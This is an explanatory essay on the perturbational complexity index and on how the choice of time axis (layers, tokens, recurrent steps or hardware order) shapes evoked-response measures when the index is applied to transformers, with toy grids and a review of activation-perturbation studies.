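# Defining the time course of an evoked response in a neural network

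## How the brain's response to a pulse is timed, and what networks offer instead

An evoked response is the change that a perturbation causes in a system's later activity. Researchers measure it in the brain by delivering a brief stimulus and recording brain activity over the milliseconds that follow. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) scores how hard the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is to compress. Neurologists value it because it can help tell whether a patient is conscious even if the patient cannot speak, move or follow instructions. The index draws on integrated information theory, according to which a conscious brain should react to a disturbance in a way that is both widespread and varied.

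PCI's arithmetic works on any table with one row per recorded location, one column per moment, and a 1 wherever activity departs from normal. Activity in an artificial neural network can fill such a table, and researchers have already applied the method to small artificial agents. The difficulty is deciding what the columns should be. In a brain recording they follow clock time, but a network has several orderings of its states that could replace the clock, and "spreading", "fading" and "returning" mean something different on each. A protocol's time axis is the ordering by which it counts some states as earlier and others as later, and a step is one unit along that axis.

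### From pulse to score

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil against the scalp induces a brief electric field in the cortex beneath it. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the resulting voltages at electrodes all over the head. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced PCI with 208 such sessions from 52 people, and uses one awake volunteer as its illustration. The team recorded from 60 electrodes and averaged the voltages over 150 pulses, which preserves activity that consistently follows the pulse and cancels most of the unrelated activity.

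A scalp electrode records a mixture of signals from many cortical areas, so the next stage uses a model of the head to estimate the currents at a large number of cortical sources from the voltages. The recording from before each pulse serves as a baseline, showing how large the ordinary fluctuations are. A bootstrap test, which resamples the data to find out what chance alone would produce, then identifies the currents too large to be ordinary. The result is a binary matrix SS(x,t), with a 1 where source x is significantly active at time sample t and a 0 everywhere else. Its columns cover the first 300 milliseconds (ms) after the pulse.

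Unlike PCI, complexity measures for spontaneous EEG don't depend on the time of a pulse. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* (2023), a study of the drug psilocybin, computed both kinds of measure. The spontaneous measure needs a threshold, but it doesn't divide the recording into periods before and after a pulse.

The matrix then goes through a compression algorithm. Lempel-Ziv complexity counts the new phrases needed to build a sequence by copying from what came before. The sixteen digits 0101010101010101 need three phrases: a 0, a 1, and one copy that runs to the end. The less regular 0001101001000101 needs six (0, 001, 10, 100, 1000, 101).

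Raw counts from different recordings are hard to compare, since a longer sequence tends to need more phrases whatever it contains. *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* (2025), a study of ordinary sleep EEG, corrects for length alone. PCI also corrects for how much activity there was. Let L be the number of entries in the matrix, p₁ the fraction of them that are 1, and c_L the phrase count. The source entropy is

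$$H(L) = -p_1\log_2 p_1 - (1-p_1)\log_2(1-p_1)$$

and the index is

$$\mathrm{PCI} = c_L\,\frac{\log_2 L}{L\,H(L)}.$$

For a random sequence, c_L approaches L·H(L)/log₂L as L grows, so PCI approaches 1. The awake volunteer scored 0.55.

Casali and colleagues obtained waking scores between 0.44 and 0.67 in 32 healthy people, and neither the site nor the strength of the pulse made a significant difference. When they also measured 24 of these people in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia, scores fell to between 0.12 and 0.31, with no overlap. The patient data covered only 20 people but showed the same pattern. Six in a vegetative state scored 0.19 to 0.31, and two with locked-in syndrome, who are aware but almost completely paralysed, scored 0.51 to 0.62. The method has changed little since. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026) describes the same normalized compression, and adds that researchers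 typically keep the highest value found across stimulation sites.

### When the activity arrives

The classic timing result predates the index. In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005), Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues stimulated the premotor area, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning movement. In quiet wakefulness, the stimulated site responded at about 15 ms, followed by a sequence of waves that moved to connected areas several centimetres away. In non-rapid-eye-movement (NREM) sleep, the stage that includes deep sleep, the first response was stronger but died away quickly and did not spread beyond the site.

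Casali and colleagues computed PCI cumulatively over the time after the pulse. Immediately after the pulse, it rose at about the same rate in every state of consciousness. From about 100 ms, it kept rising in waking subjects but levelled off in the other states. The largest differences built up between 50 and 150 ms. The team relates this delay to the time cortical networks need to establish distributed interactions through feedforward and feedback connections. A recording that stopped at 50 ms would therefore have captured the full local response but missed most of the difference between waking and sleep.

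The curves show the timing of complexity. Peaks in the scalp voltage come closer to showing when a wave arrives at a given spot. Bai, Xia and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*, followed a 47-year-old woman with severe brain injury through twenty days of magnetic treatment. At the start, a pulse to her prefrontal cortex produced a simple wave with peaks at about 35 and 60 ms. After the twenty sessions she also had a peak at about 180 ms, as healthy women of her age did, and significant activity extended to the opposite side of the brain. Her PCI rose from 0.28 to 0.37. This was one patient without a control, so the treatment may not have caused these changes, but the latencies fit the group data, in which a simple early response comes within some tens of milliseconds and the more elaborate part after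 about 100 ms.

A response can last longer without being more complex. Casali and colleagues recorded the same person awake and in NREM sleep with pulses of equal strength (90 volts per metre at the cortex), then again in NREM sleep with a much stronger pulse (160 volts per metre). In sleep, the weaker pulse produced the short local response, while the stronger one set off a slow wave that kept many regions active together for a few hundred milliseconds. PCI was still only 0.21 and 0.23 in the two sleep recordings, compared with 0.51 awake. When hundreds of sources switch on and off together, most rows of the matrix are nearly identical, so it compresses well. PCI is high only when activity travels far and different places respond at different times, and the second condition can only be defined for a response with a time axis.

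### Counting changes of state

Source modelling makes PCI slow to compute and limits it to dense scalp recordings. To avoid both problems, *A fast and general method to empirically estimate the complexity of brain responses* (Comolatti, Pigorini and colleagues, 2019) introduced a second version, PCIst ("st" for state transitions), which works directly on the evoked voltages.

A matrix decomposition first reduces the channels to a few principal components, each a weighted combination of channels. The method keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the strength of the response and discards those that barely exceed the noise. For each remaining component it computes the distance between the signal's values at every pair of time samples, once within the baseline and once within the response. A threshold ε then divides the pairs. Two moments closer than ε count as the same state, and two moments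 further apart count as different states. Every crossing between "same" and "different" is a transition, roughly one of the ups and downs of the signal. The method averages the transitions (NST), tries many values of ε, and settles on the value ε* at which the response exceeds the baseline by most:

$$\Delta NST_n = T_R\left[NST_n^{\text{res}}(\varepsilon^*) - k\,NST_n^{\text{base}}(\varepsilon^*)\right], \qquad PCI^{ST} = \sum_n \Delta NST_n$$

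T_R is the number of time samples in the response, and k, set at 1.2, controls how heavily the baseline counts against it.

In 382 sessions with 108 healthy people, PCIst averaged 47.9 in wakefulness and 14.2 in sleep or anaesthesia. It separated wakefulness from the other states about as well as the original PCI (an area under the curve of 0.998 against 0.995, where 1 is perfect), and took less than a second per session instead of four or five minutes. The two scores correlated strongly but not perfectly, at 0.82.

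PCIst is also the product of two factors, the number of components and the average number of transitions per component. Waking responses had about 7.2 components with 6.7 transitions each, and unconscious responses had about 4.0 with 3.5 each. Randomly shuffling the time samples of a response changes the transitions completely but leaves the components the same, because the decomposition depends only on which patterns across channels occur and how strongly. Similarly, shuffling the columns of the matrix in the original PCI changes the phrase count but not L, p₁ or H(L). An experimenter who puts a network's states in an arbitrary order will therefore still get a score, part of which will be valid, and the output won't show the mistake.

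### Sampling rate and window length

In the brain, a millisecond is a millisecond however often the amplifier samples it. The scores do not all share this indifference.

PCIst depends little on the sampling rate. NST is an average per time sample, so if the amplifier samples twice as fast, the same ups and downs spread over twice as many samples and the average halves. PCIst multiplies that average by T_R, which doubles, and the product stays the same. When Comolatti and colleagues reduced their recordings from 725 samples a second to 200, the average scores stayed stable. They point out, however, that PCIst grows with the length of the response, so a signal that keeps moving up and down at the same rate for twice as long scores about twice as high. They used a 300 ms window for magnetic pulses and one of nearly 600 ms for electrical pulses inside the skull, where waves of activity lasted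 up to 600 ms. Absolute values from those two windows are not comparable. A regular oscillation also keeps adding transitions for as long as it lasts, even though a compression algorithm would reduce it to almost nothing, so PCIst is suitable only for short, transient responses.

The sixteen-digit sequence above illustrates how sampling rate affects the original PCI. It has six ones, so H is 0.954, and it divides into six phrases, so the score is 6 × 4 / (16 × 0.954) ≈ 1.57. If an amplifier samples the same signal twice as often, every digit appears twice. The resulting 32 digits divide into seven phrases, and the score falls to 7 × 5 / (32 × 0.954) ≈ 1.15. A matrix with many rows will behave less neatly, but its score should also fall, since oversampling mostly adds columns that nearly repeat their neighbours.

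Extending the window into silence distorts the score much less. With sixteen zeros appended, the sequence again divides into seven phrases, but the entropy drops to 0.696 and the score is 1.57, as before. With 48 zeros, the score is 1.46. The entropy term is included to make the score depend as little as possible on the total amount of activity.

All of these toy values are above 1, the supposed value for a maximally complex response, because that limit holds only for long sequences. A 300 ms window at 725 samples a second has about 217 columns, and far more rows than columns if the rows are cortical sources. A large language model typically has between a few dozen and a little over a hundred layers, so treating layers as time gives fewer columns, and sampling faster can't add more. If the matrix also has few channels, its PCI values may not be comparable with the published brain values,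 even if everything else carries over.

### Five properties of a time axis in milliseconds

A brain recording can be read as a sequence of events largely because of five properties. These properties don't appear in the formulas because measuring time in milliseconds already provides them.

1. The same channels exist at every step. A row of the matrix follows one cortical source through the whole 300 ms. A run of 1s in the row means that the source stayed active, and a first 1 in another row means that activity has reached a new place. Source modelling does blur the rows, because 60 electrodes cannot pin down a much larger number of sources, but it applies the same blur at every moment. If the rows stood for different things in different columns, "still active" and "has spread" would lose their meaning.

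2. The same rule carries each step to the next. The wiring of the cortex hardly changes in 300 ms, and whatever does change that fast, such as the fatigue of neurons that have just fired, belongs to the state on which the rule acts. Simulations make this explicit. Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, connected 68 brain regions with delays that depend on the length of the nerve tracts between them. Changing one parameter, the strength of neuronal adaptation, moved the model from wake-like to sleep-like activity, and its PCI was higher in the wake-like state. Bensaid, Modolo and colleagues (2019), in *COALIA*, did something comparable with 66 regions by changing the coupling between thalamus and cortex. Within a run of either model, the equations stay put. So when a response fades, the system's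 own dynamics have damped it. With a different rule at every step, fading might only reflect the order in which the rules happen to come.

3. Activity can return to where it was. Cortical areas connect in both directions, and a wave can leave a region, excite another and come back. Return to a place differs from return to a state, in which the whole pattern of activity comes close to an earlier one. Milliseconds allow both. PCIst depends on the return of states quite directly, since it compares every moment of the response with every other.

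4. The length of a step does not depend on the response. The amplifier that Bai and colleagues used took 2,500 samples a second, later reduced to 500, regardless of what the patient's brain was doing. A response that lasts twice as long therefore fills twice as many columns, and column 40 of one recording corresponds to column 40 of another. If a strong response could stretch or shorten its own steps, duration and step count would come apart, and a comparison of perturbed with unperturbed activity might pair up the wrong moments.

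5. The record runs before the pulse and until the response dies out. The stretch before supplies the threshold for every 1 in the matrix. The silence at the end shows that the response stopped by itself, and that the experimenter did not cut it off.

Real recordings satisfy the last of these least well. Awake responses to a magnetic pulse can outlast the standard window of 300 ms. In her early recordings, Bai and colleagues' patient showed activity between 250 and 400 ms, where healthy women showed none, and the PCI window ended partway through this activity. The pulse also swamps the electrodes at the start, so the team replaced the first 20 ms with an interpolated curve, which would remove a local response at 15 ms.

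Networks allow a more direct comparison than brains do. An experimenter can run a network twice from an identical state, once with the pulse and once without, and subtract one run from the other. The difference is exact if the software is deterministic, with no need to average over 150 pulses and no artefact from the coil. Brain studies need a baseline because a brain cannot be restarted from an identical state. In a network, the unperturbed run can replace the stretch before the pulse, but it cannot make the response die out before the steps run out or provide the other four properties, which depend on how the network is built.

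### Orderings inside an artificial network

An artificial neural network is a series of arithmetic operations on vectors (lists of numbers), divided into stages called layers. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies the incoming vector by a table of learned weights, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. One run through all the layers, from input to output, is a forward pass. In a feedforward network, no layer sends its result back to an earlier layer during the pass.

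The transformer, the design behind most large language models, handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its result. Written for one position, with h_ℓ for the vector on arrival at layer ℓ,

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell, \text{earlier positions}).$$

The vector has the same number of entries at every depth. The function f has a subscript because each layer normally has its own weights. "Earlier positions" refers to attention, the operation that brings information from earlier positions into the current one. A perturbation at one token can therefore spread to later tokens in the next layer, but never to earlier tokens.

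At the end of a forward pass, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software chooses one and returns it to the network as the next input, a step called token feedback, which is repeated to produce text. To avoid recomputing everything for each new token, the software also stores results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which the network reads through attention when it processes later tokens. Earlier processing can therefore affect later tokens by two routes, and the cache carries far more information than token feedback. The chosen token is a single item from a vocabulary of many thousands, and a small perturbation may not change it. Because the cache holds fine-grained numbers for every layer and every earlier position, even a slight perturbation can alter its contents.

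A recurrent network is built differently. It carries a state s forward and updates it again and again by one rule,

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, x_t),$$

where x_t is the input at that moment. One application of the rule is a recurrent step. F has no subscript, because the weights are the same every time. State-space models, a family of sequence models, also carry a state forward, with an update that is linear in the state.

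These parts give four candidates for the time axis.

- Layer depth: the step is one layer, and the response is the difference that a pulse at one layer makes to the layers above it within a single forward pass.
- Generated tokens: the step is a full forward pass together with the choice of a token, and the response unfolds over the text that the model goes on to write.
- Recurrent or state-space steps: the step is one update of the carried state, and the response is the gap between the perturbed and the unperturbed state as the updates go on.
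- Time on the hardware: the step is a cycle of the chip, or a fixed number of microseconds, and the response is whatever differs in the physical circuits while they carry out the computation.

The same network usually has more than one of these time axes. When a language model writes a sentence, it runs every token through all its layers, and the chip takes many cycles to compute each layer. A single pulse therefore produces a response across tokens, layers and chip cycles, and the response has a different shape and number of steps along each.

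## One pulse in a small network, read along four time axes

In this example, a transformer with four layers processes a text of four tokens. Its activity fills a grid of sixteen cells, one for each layer's output at each token position. For simplicity, each layer takes input from only two positions in the layer below, its own and the one before. A pulse alters the output of layer 1 at position 1. An experimenter runs the network on the same four tokens with and without the pulse and writes a 1 in every cell whose value differs between the runs.

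Layer 2 reads the pulsed cell from positions 1 and 2, so its output changes at both. Layer 3 changes at positions 1 to 3, and layer 4 changes everywhere. (This assumes that changes never cancel out exactly.)

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

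The pulse changes ten cells. The choice of a time axis alters none of them, only the order in which they count as happening.

### Spreading by layer, fading by token

When layers are the time axis, the four positions are the channels, and the successive columns of the response matrix are 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111. The response starts at one position and spreads to all four. When tokens are the time axis, the four layers are the channels, and the columns are 1111, 0111, 0011 and 0001. The response starts in all four layers and shrinks to one. The two matrices contain the same entries, since each is the transpose of the other.

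Both patterns follow from the wiring alone. The change moves one position further with each layer, so it first reaches position t at layer t and can appear in only 5 − t layers. At position 4 it appears in one layer here, but it would appear in five if the network had eight layers. The fading by token therefore depends on the network's depth, whereas a response in the cortex fades because the cortex damps it. *CItruS* (2024), a paper on processing long texts, describes the same effect in models whose attention covers a limited window, where a token's information disappears from a given layer after a fixed number of later tokens. That number is larger for higher layers. In the table, for example, the change is gone from layer 3 by position 4.

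The ones and zeros also don't show how large each change is. If every layer adds the two values it reads, a pulse of size 1 produces differences of 1, 0, 0, 0 in layer 1; 1, 1, 0, 0 in layer 2; 1, 2, 1, 0 in layer 3; and 1, 3, 3, 1 in layer 4. Summed over layers, the response is 4 at the first token, 6 at the second, 4 at the third and 1 at the fourth. So the number of changed layers falls steadily, while the total change rises before it falls.

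### Six phrases or five

Lempel-Ziv complexity needs a single sequence, so someone has to decide how to join the columns. *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses*, a study of magnetic brain recordings under ketamine, LSD and psilocybin, joined its binary matrix observation by observation, with all channels at one moment followed by all channels at the next. The same convention gives these two sequences here, with bars between the phrases:

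- Layer order, 1000110011101111: 1 | 0 | 001 | 1001 | 1101 | 111, which makes six phrases.
- Token order, 1111011100110001: 1 | 1110 | 11100 | 11000 | 1, which makes five.

In this parse, one new digit follows each copy. A copy may include digits from the phrase it is building, which is how the second phrase in token order gets three 1s from a single earlier 1. The last phrase may end in the middle of a copy.

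Transposing the matrix, like shuffling its columns, changes only the phrase count in the PCI formula. The entropy is 0.954 in both orders, and the score is 1.57 in layer order and 1.31 in token order. This small gap shows that reading order matters, but not that the response is more complex along one axis than the other. The gap also disappears under a different algorithm. The parses above use Lempel and Ziv's 1976 definition, but the magnetic recording study used their 1978 variant, which keeps a list of phrases and cuts the sequence whenever it meets a phrase not yet on the list. That variant finds seven different phrases in each sequence, plus a leftover piece that repeats an earlier phrase.

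Reading order may also have little effect on the score for larger grids. *Neural Redshift* (2024) evaluated untrained networks over a grid of inputs and measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the outputs. Reading the grid in a snake, a zig-zag or a spiral made very little difference. This is somewhat reassuring about the score, but a spreading response and a fading one are still different even if their scores are similar.

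Code that joined the matrix channel by channel, instead of moment by moment, would swap the two counts, because reading one matrix along its rows gives the same sequence as reading the other down its columns. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* describes PCI's binary matrix as flattened before scoring, while an implementation of PCI on GitHub uses a two-dimensional version of the algorithm. A network's PCI value is hard to reproduce unless the publisher states both the joining rule and the time axis.

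### Which cell can affect which

Write (ℓ, t) for the output of layer ℓ at position t, and let W be the number of positions that each layer reads, counting its own. As long as the text stays fixed, a change at (ℓ, t) can affect another cell (ℓ′, t′) only if

$$\ell' > \ell, \qquad t' \ge t, \qquad t' - t \le (W-1)(\ell' - \ell).$$

Influence moves up through the layers. With each layer it can move at most W − 1 positions later, and it never moves to an earlier position. With W = 2 and a pulse at (1, 1), the conditions reduce to t′ ≤ ℓ′, which gives the staircase in the table. DeLise and Cromelin (2026) derive the limit of W − 1 positions per layer in *Thinking Outside the Box*, a study of how long information survives in a transformer with a small cache.

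The rule leaves many pairs of cells unordered. For example, layer 2 at position 1 cannot affect layer 1 at position 2, because influence never moves down a layer, and the reverse is impossible because influence never moves back to an earlier position. Layer order puts the layer 1 cell first, while token order puts the position 1 cell first. Neither order places an effect before its cause, though token order can put both in the same step. An experimenter can therefore defend either order for a fixed text.

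### Feeding the output back

This example assumes that the text is fixed, but in ordinary text generation the model chooses the token for position 2 from the output of layer 4 at position 1. If the pulse changes that output enough to change the token, layer 1 receives a different input at position 2, and all four layers change there. The same happens at positions 3 and 4 if each changed output changes the next token.

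All sixteen cells are now 1. The sequence 1111111111111111 has only two phrases, a 1 and a copy that runs to the end. The response is wider and less complex than before, similar to the slow wave that a strong magnetic pulse sets off in a sleeping brain. PCI is undefined here because a matrix of all ones has zero entropy, and the formula divides by entropy.

Feedback also means that layer order is no longer causal order. Layer 1 at position 2 now depends on layer 4 at position 1, so an event at step 4 on the layer axis causes an event at step 1. The change passes up through the whole stack and back into layer 1 three times, but a plot by layer shows all four positions changing at the first step. An experimenter reading that plot may wrongly conclude that the pulse spread instantly.

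Once feedback connects every position to the next, a cell can affect everything at later positions and everything above it at its own position, provided that the tokens change. Any two cells can therefore be ordered by token, then by layer within each token. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about whole forward passes: each depends on the output of the one before, so generation forms a single chain. When a model writes text, an experimenter can keep a causal time axis either by taking tokens as time or by forcing both runs to read the same tokens, which removes the feedback and restores the staircase.

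The tokens will not always change, however. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A pulse too weak to get through this narrow channel leaves the tokens unchanged, and the response stays at ten cells even though the model is generating freely. A small difference in pulse strength can therefore determine whether the response has ten cells or sixteen.

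Several groups have built transformers in which feedback doesn't have to pass through this bottleneck. Tirosh and colleagues feed back the chosen token along with the model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, up to 1,024 of them in their pretrained models. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) feeds back the whole vector from the top layer. In such a network, a pulse can re-enter layer 1 even if the text doesn't change, so forcing the tokens to match would no longer remove the feedback. The idea goes back at least to *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020), which describes a network that forms its lowest representation at each moment from the highest ones of the past.

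In a standard model, feedback starts only where the prompt ends. Suppose that positions 1 and 2 hold a prompt and the model writes the tokens at positions 3 and 4. The prompt fixes the token at position 2, so layer 1 stays unchanged there. By position 3, the altered output has come back as a new token. From layer 1 to layer 4, the rows of the grid are 1011, 1111, 1111 and 1111. Layer 1 changes at position 1, is unchanged at position 2 and changes again at position 3, so activity really has returned to it. With the whole text fixed, this cannot happen after a pulse at (1, 1), because nothing would carry the change back down to layer 1.

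### One layer applied four times

Suppose the network has a single layer that it applies four times, instead of four separate layers, and the text is again held fixed. This is the smallest case of a looped transformer, which *LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a block of shared layers that the model runs repeatedly before it produces an output. The paper shows that repeated passes through a limited attention window reach about as far back as the same number of stacked layers. The grid in the example is also the same as with four separate layers: 1000, 1100, 1110, 1111, with six phrases in layer order and five in token order.

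The 1s at position 2, from the second row of the table down, used to mean that three layers, each with its own weights, produced a different output there. They now mean that one unit changed at the second moment and stayed changed. "Spreading" now literally describes what happens across four units over four moments under a constant rule, much as in a brain recording.

Token order, by contrast, is less meaningful in the looped network. The column 1111 at position 1 used to mean that four parts of the network had changed. Now it means that one part changed on all four passes, so an experimenter who treats the passes as separate channels counts the same unit four times. Both networks give the same matrix and score, so you can't tell from these which kind of network produced them.

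### What the hardware computes first

The order in which the chip computes the cells depends on how the text arrives. When a user submits a finished prompt, the software can process all the positions together, because each layer needs only results from the layer below. The chip computes layer 1 for the whole text, then layer 2, and so on. In this simplified picture, the response takes four hardware steps and spreads over one, two, three and then four positions, as it does in layer order.

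Suppose the software instead feeds in the same four tokens one at a time. The chip computes one cell per step and takes each token through all four layers before starting on the next. The response now covers sixteen steps, and the signal is 1111011100110001. It is on for bursts of four, three, two and one steps, separated by gaps of one, two and three steps. On an oscilloscope this would look like a damped echo. The echo comes entirely from the schedule, because the tokens, the weights and the ten changed cells are the same as before.

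Other orders are also permissible. *TeraPipe* (2021), a method for training large language models on many processors, passes slices of a text from one group of layers to the next, which is possible because no position depends on a later one. If every layer of the small network had its own processor and every slice were one token, the work would cross the grid diagonally, with layer 2 handling position 1 while layer 1 handled position 2. The number of changed cells at successive steps would then be 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1. Whether the same response spreads, flickers, or rises and falls therefore depends on the order chosen by the engineer who wrote the scheduling software.

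Token feedback removes most of this freedom. The chip cannot start on position 2 until layer 4 has finished position 1, so it has to follow token order. Wang and colleagues explain that a given text can be processed in parallel because a layer never reads higher layers at earlier positions, but that this rule brings no such benefit when the model has to generate one token at a time.

### When attention reaches every earlier position

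The example uses a window of two positions to stay readable, but real windows are far wider. Muse Glimmer, one of the models that DeLise and Cromelin tested, alternates three layers that read 2,048 positions with one that reads every earlier position. In many transformers, every layer can read every earlier position. The third condition of the rule then no longer applies, and a change at (ℓ, t) can affect every cell in a higher layer at the same or a later position.

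In the small network with fixed text, the grid becomes 1000, 1111, 1111, 1111. By layer, the response covers one position in the first layer and all four in every later layer. By token, it covers four layers at the first token and three at every later token. The grid splits into four phrases in layer order (1 | 0 | 001 | 11111111111) and three in token order (1 | 1110 | 11101110111). The narrow window caused both the gradual spread and the gradual fade.

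With full attention, the cells that a pulse can reach always form a rectangle, which compresses very well. The response can be complex only if some cells inside the rectangle don't change significantly. The rule of influence determines the outer limit of a response, and the trained weights determine what happens within it.

DeLise and Cromelin's experiments suggest that those contents vary a good deal between models. They placed a secret code in a text, followed it with filler, and let each of five models keep results for only the latest 512 positions. After the code's own entry had left the cache, a model could recover the code only if later positions had picked up the information, and all five models had a path for this. Just past the point where the entry became unreadable, Qwen2.5 0.5B chose the right code out of four in 32% of trials, hardly better than the 25% expected by chance. Llama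 3.1 8B scored 82%, Mistral 7B 97% and Muse Glimmer 100%. In a second version of the test, eight positions further on, Mistral still scored 89% and Muse Glimmer 96%, but Llama dropped to 56% and both Qwen models were close to chance.

The two strongest models use attention windows in their published designs, which may have taught them to pass information along, but the five models also differ in size and training. The test measures only answers, so it would miss any trace of the code in a model's activations that was too weak to change its answer.

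## Layer depth as time: displaced activations in language models

Several groups have altered the activations at one layer of a real language model during a forward pass and tracked the effects through later layers, as in the four-layer example. Some report that the altered state drifts back towards the path it would otherwise have taken, which resembles a cortical response dying away after a pulse. But a perturbation can look smaller at later layers either because those layers have removed it or because the rest of the activity has grown.

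### Moving Llama's activations to a new place

Neuroscientists often describe the joint activity of many neurons as a path through a space of possible states. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, applied this description to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. Each layer has two sublayers, attention followed by a small feedforward network (an MLP) that processes each token position separately. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the last token's residual stream at the entrance to every sublayer, so one forward pass gives a path of 64 points, each with 4,096 coordinates. Most of the analyses use 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia.

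The speed of the path, measured as the distance between successive points, ‖h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ‖, stays roughly constant in the early layers, then rises slightly, and rises most steeply in the last third of the model.

The displacement experiment used a grid, typically with ten points along each side, over the plane spanned by the two directions in which the recorded states varied most. Each grid point was converted back into a full state, which replaced the actual state at the input to one layer. The text was always the line "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." The middle column below is calculated from the count of 64 recorded states.

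| Displaced at layer | Recorded states still to come | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | Paths vary widely and often end far from the undisturbed one |
| 7 | 49 | Paths return towards the undisturbed one |
| 15 | 33 | Paths return towards the undisturbed one |
| 23 | 17 | Paths return towards the undisturbed one |
| 31 | 1 | Paths deviate even more drastically than from layer 0 |

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the model has stable channels that hold its states on course, and that it may correct its own errors.

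The failure to recover at layer 31 is almost no evidence about stability, because the path has only one recorded state in which to recover. A path displaced at layer 0 has all the later layers in which to return and still doesn't. But at layer 0 the stream holds only the token's embedding, the vector that represents a token before the model has processed any context. Replacing it is more like changing the word than disturbing how the model processes it, and there is no reason a network should recover from a different input.

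The three recoveries are also less clear than they look. A grid point fixes two coordinates, and the conversion sets the others to their average over all texts and layers, so the displaced state loses nearly everything specific to the prompt. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the method may not capture how the model responds to subtler changes. They also show the return only in those two dimensions, so a difference in the other 4,094 would be invisible.

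If the other tokens keep their normal states, later layers can also read them through attention and rebuild what the last token has lost. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang et al., 2026) makes the general point that the last token's state is not a closed dynamical system, since other positions keep acting on it. A return to the usual path may therefore come from the undisturbed context, even if the displaced state has no tendency to return on its own.

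### Dilution

The norm of the residual stream (its length as a vector) grows as the stream passes through the network. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) explains why this happens in the common design where each block normalizes its input. The block normalizes only the copy it reads, then adds its result to the stream itself, which nothing scales back down. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the average norm rises from 9.26 to 941.86 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a smaller relative of the model above. The paper places the second value at layer 31, but this model has only 16 layers, so the figures are safer to treat as order-of-magnitude estimates.

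Suppose the activation's norm grows from 10 to 100 while a perturbation keeps a norm of 1. The perturbation's relative size falls from 10% to 1%, even though no layer has reduced it.

This dilution does weaken the perturbation's influence. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that a block that normalizes its input responds far more to the direction of the stream than to its length, and a perturbation of 1% hardly changes the direction. But the perturbation would fade in the same way whatever it contained. A comparable case in the brain would be a constant evoked current in a cortex whose background activity grew tenfold within 300 ms. An observer who divided the current by the background activity would see the response die away, but would be wrong to conclude that the cortex had damped it.

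The same growth makes the acceleration that Fernando and Guitchounts found harder to interpret. If the stream lengthens by a fixed percentage at each step, the steps get longer too. They also found that the cosine similarity between successive states, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, rises with depth. So the state moves farther with each successive step, while its direction changes less.

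To separate dilution from correction, an experimenter can split the difference between the two runs into a part along the original perturbation and a part at right angles to it. Hu and colleagues write δ_a for the difference at an earlier layer and δ_b for the difference at a later one:

$$\delta_b = (1+q)\,\delta_a + r, \qquad \frac{\|\delta_b\|^2}{\|\delta_a\|^2} = (1+q)^2 + \rho^2$$

Here r is the sideways part and ρ is its length divided by the length of δ_a. If the layers in between don't respond to the perturbation, q and ρ are both zero. A negative q means that these layers have added a component in the opposite direction to the perturbation.

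The next table applies this to a perturbation of norm 1 in a stream whose norm grows from 10 to 100, assuming the perturbation is always at right angles to the stream. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the perturbed and unperturbed states.

| | Difference along the original perturbation | Total difference | Relative size | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.99504 |
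| Later, no correction (q = 0, ρ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.99995 |
| Later, cancellation (q = −0.9, ρ = 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.00000 |
| Later, cancellation with sideways growth (q = −0.9, ρ = 2) | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2% | 0.99980 |

The cosine moves towards 1 in all three later rows, including the last, where the total difference has doubled. The cosine can therefore return towards 1 with correction, without correction, or while the response is still growing.

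### Injected vectors that fade

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested whether the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B could detect changes to its own activations. They built vectors for concepts such as dust and betrayal. For simple nouns, they took the model's activations for the word and subtracted its average activations for a set of unrelated words. They scaled each vector to length 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream at the tokens of one sentence.

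Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the perturbed and unperturbed streams returned towards 1, and the projection of their difference onto the injected vector decayed exponentially. The team takes this as a sign that the network actively attenuates perturbations.

The projection can support that conclusion, but the cosine can't, because the team doesn't divide the projection by the length of the stream. The projection corresponds to the first column of the table, which stays at 1 under dilution. It falls only if later layers write less along the injected vector in the perturbed run than in the unperturbed one.

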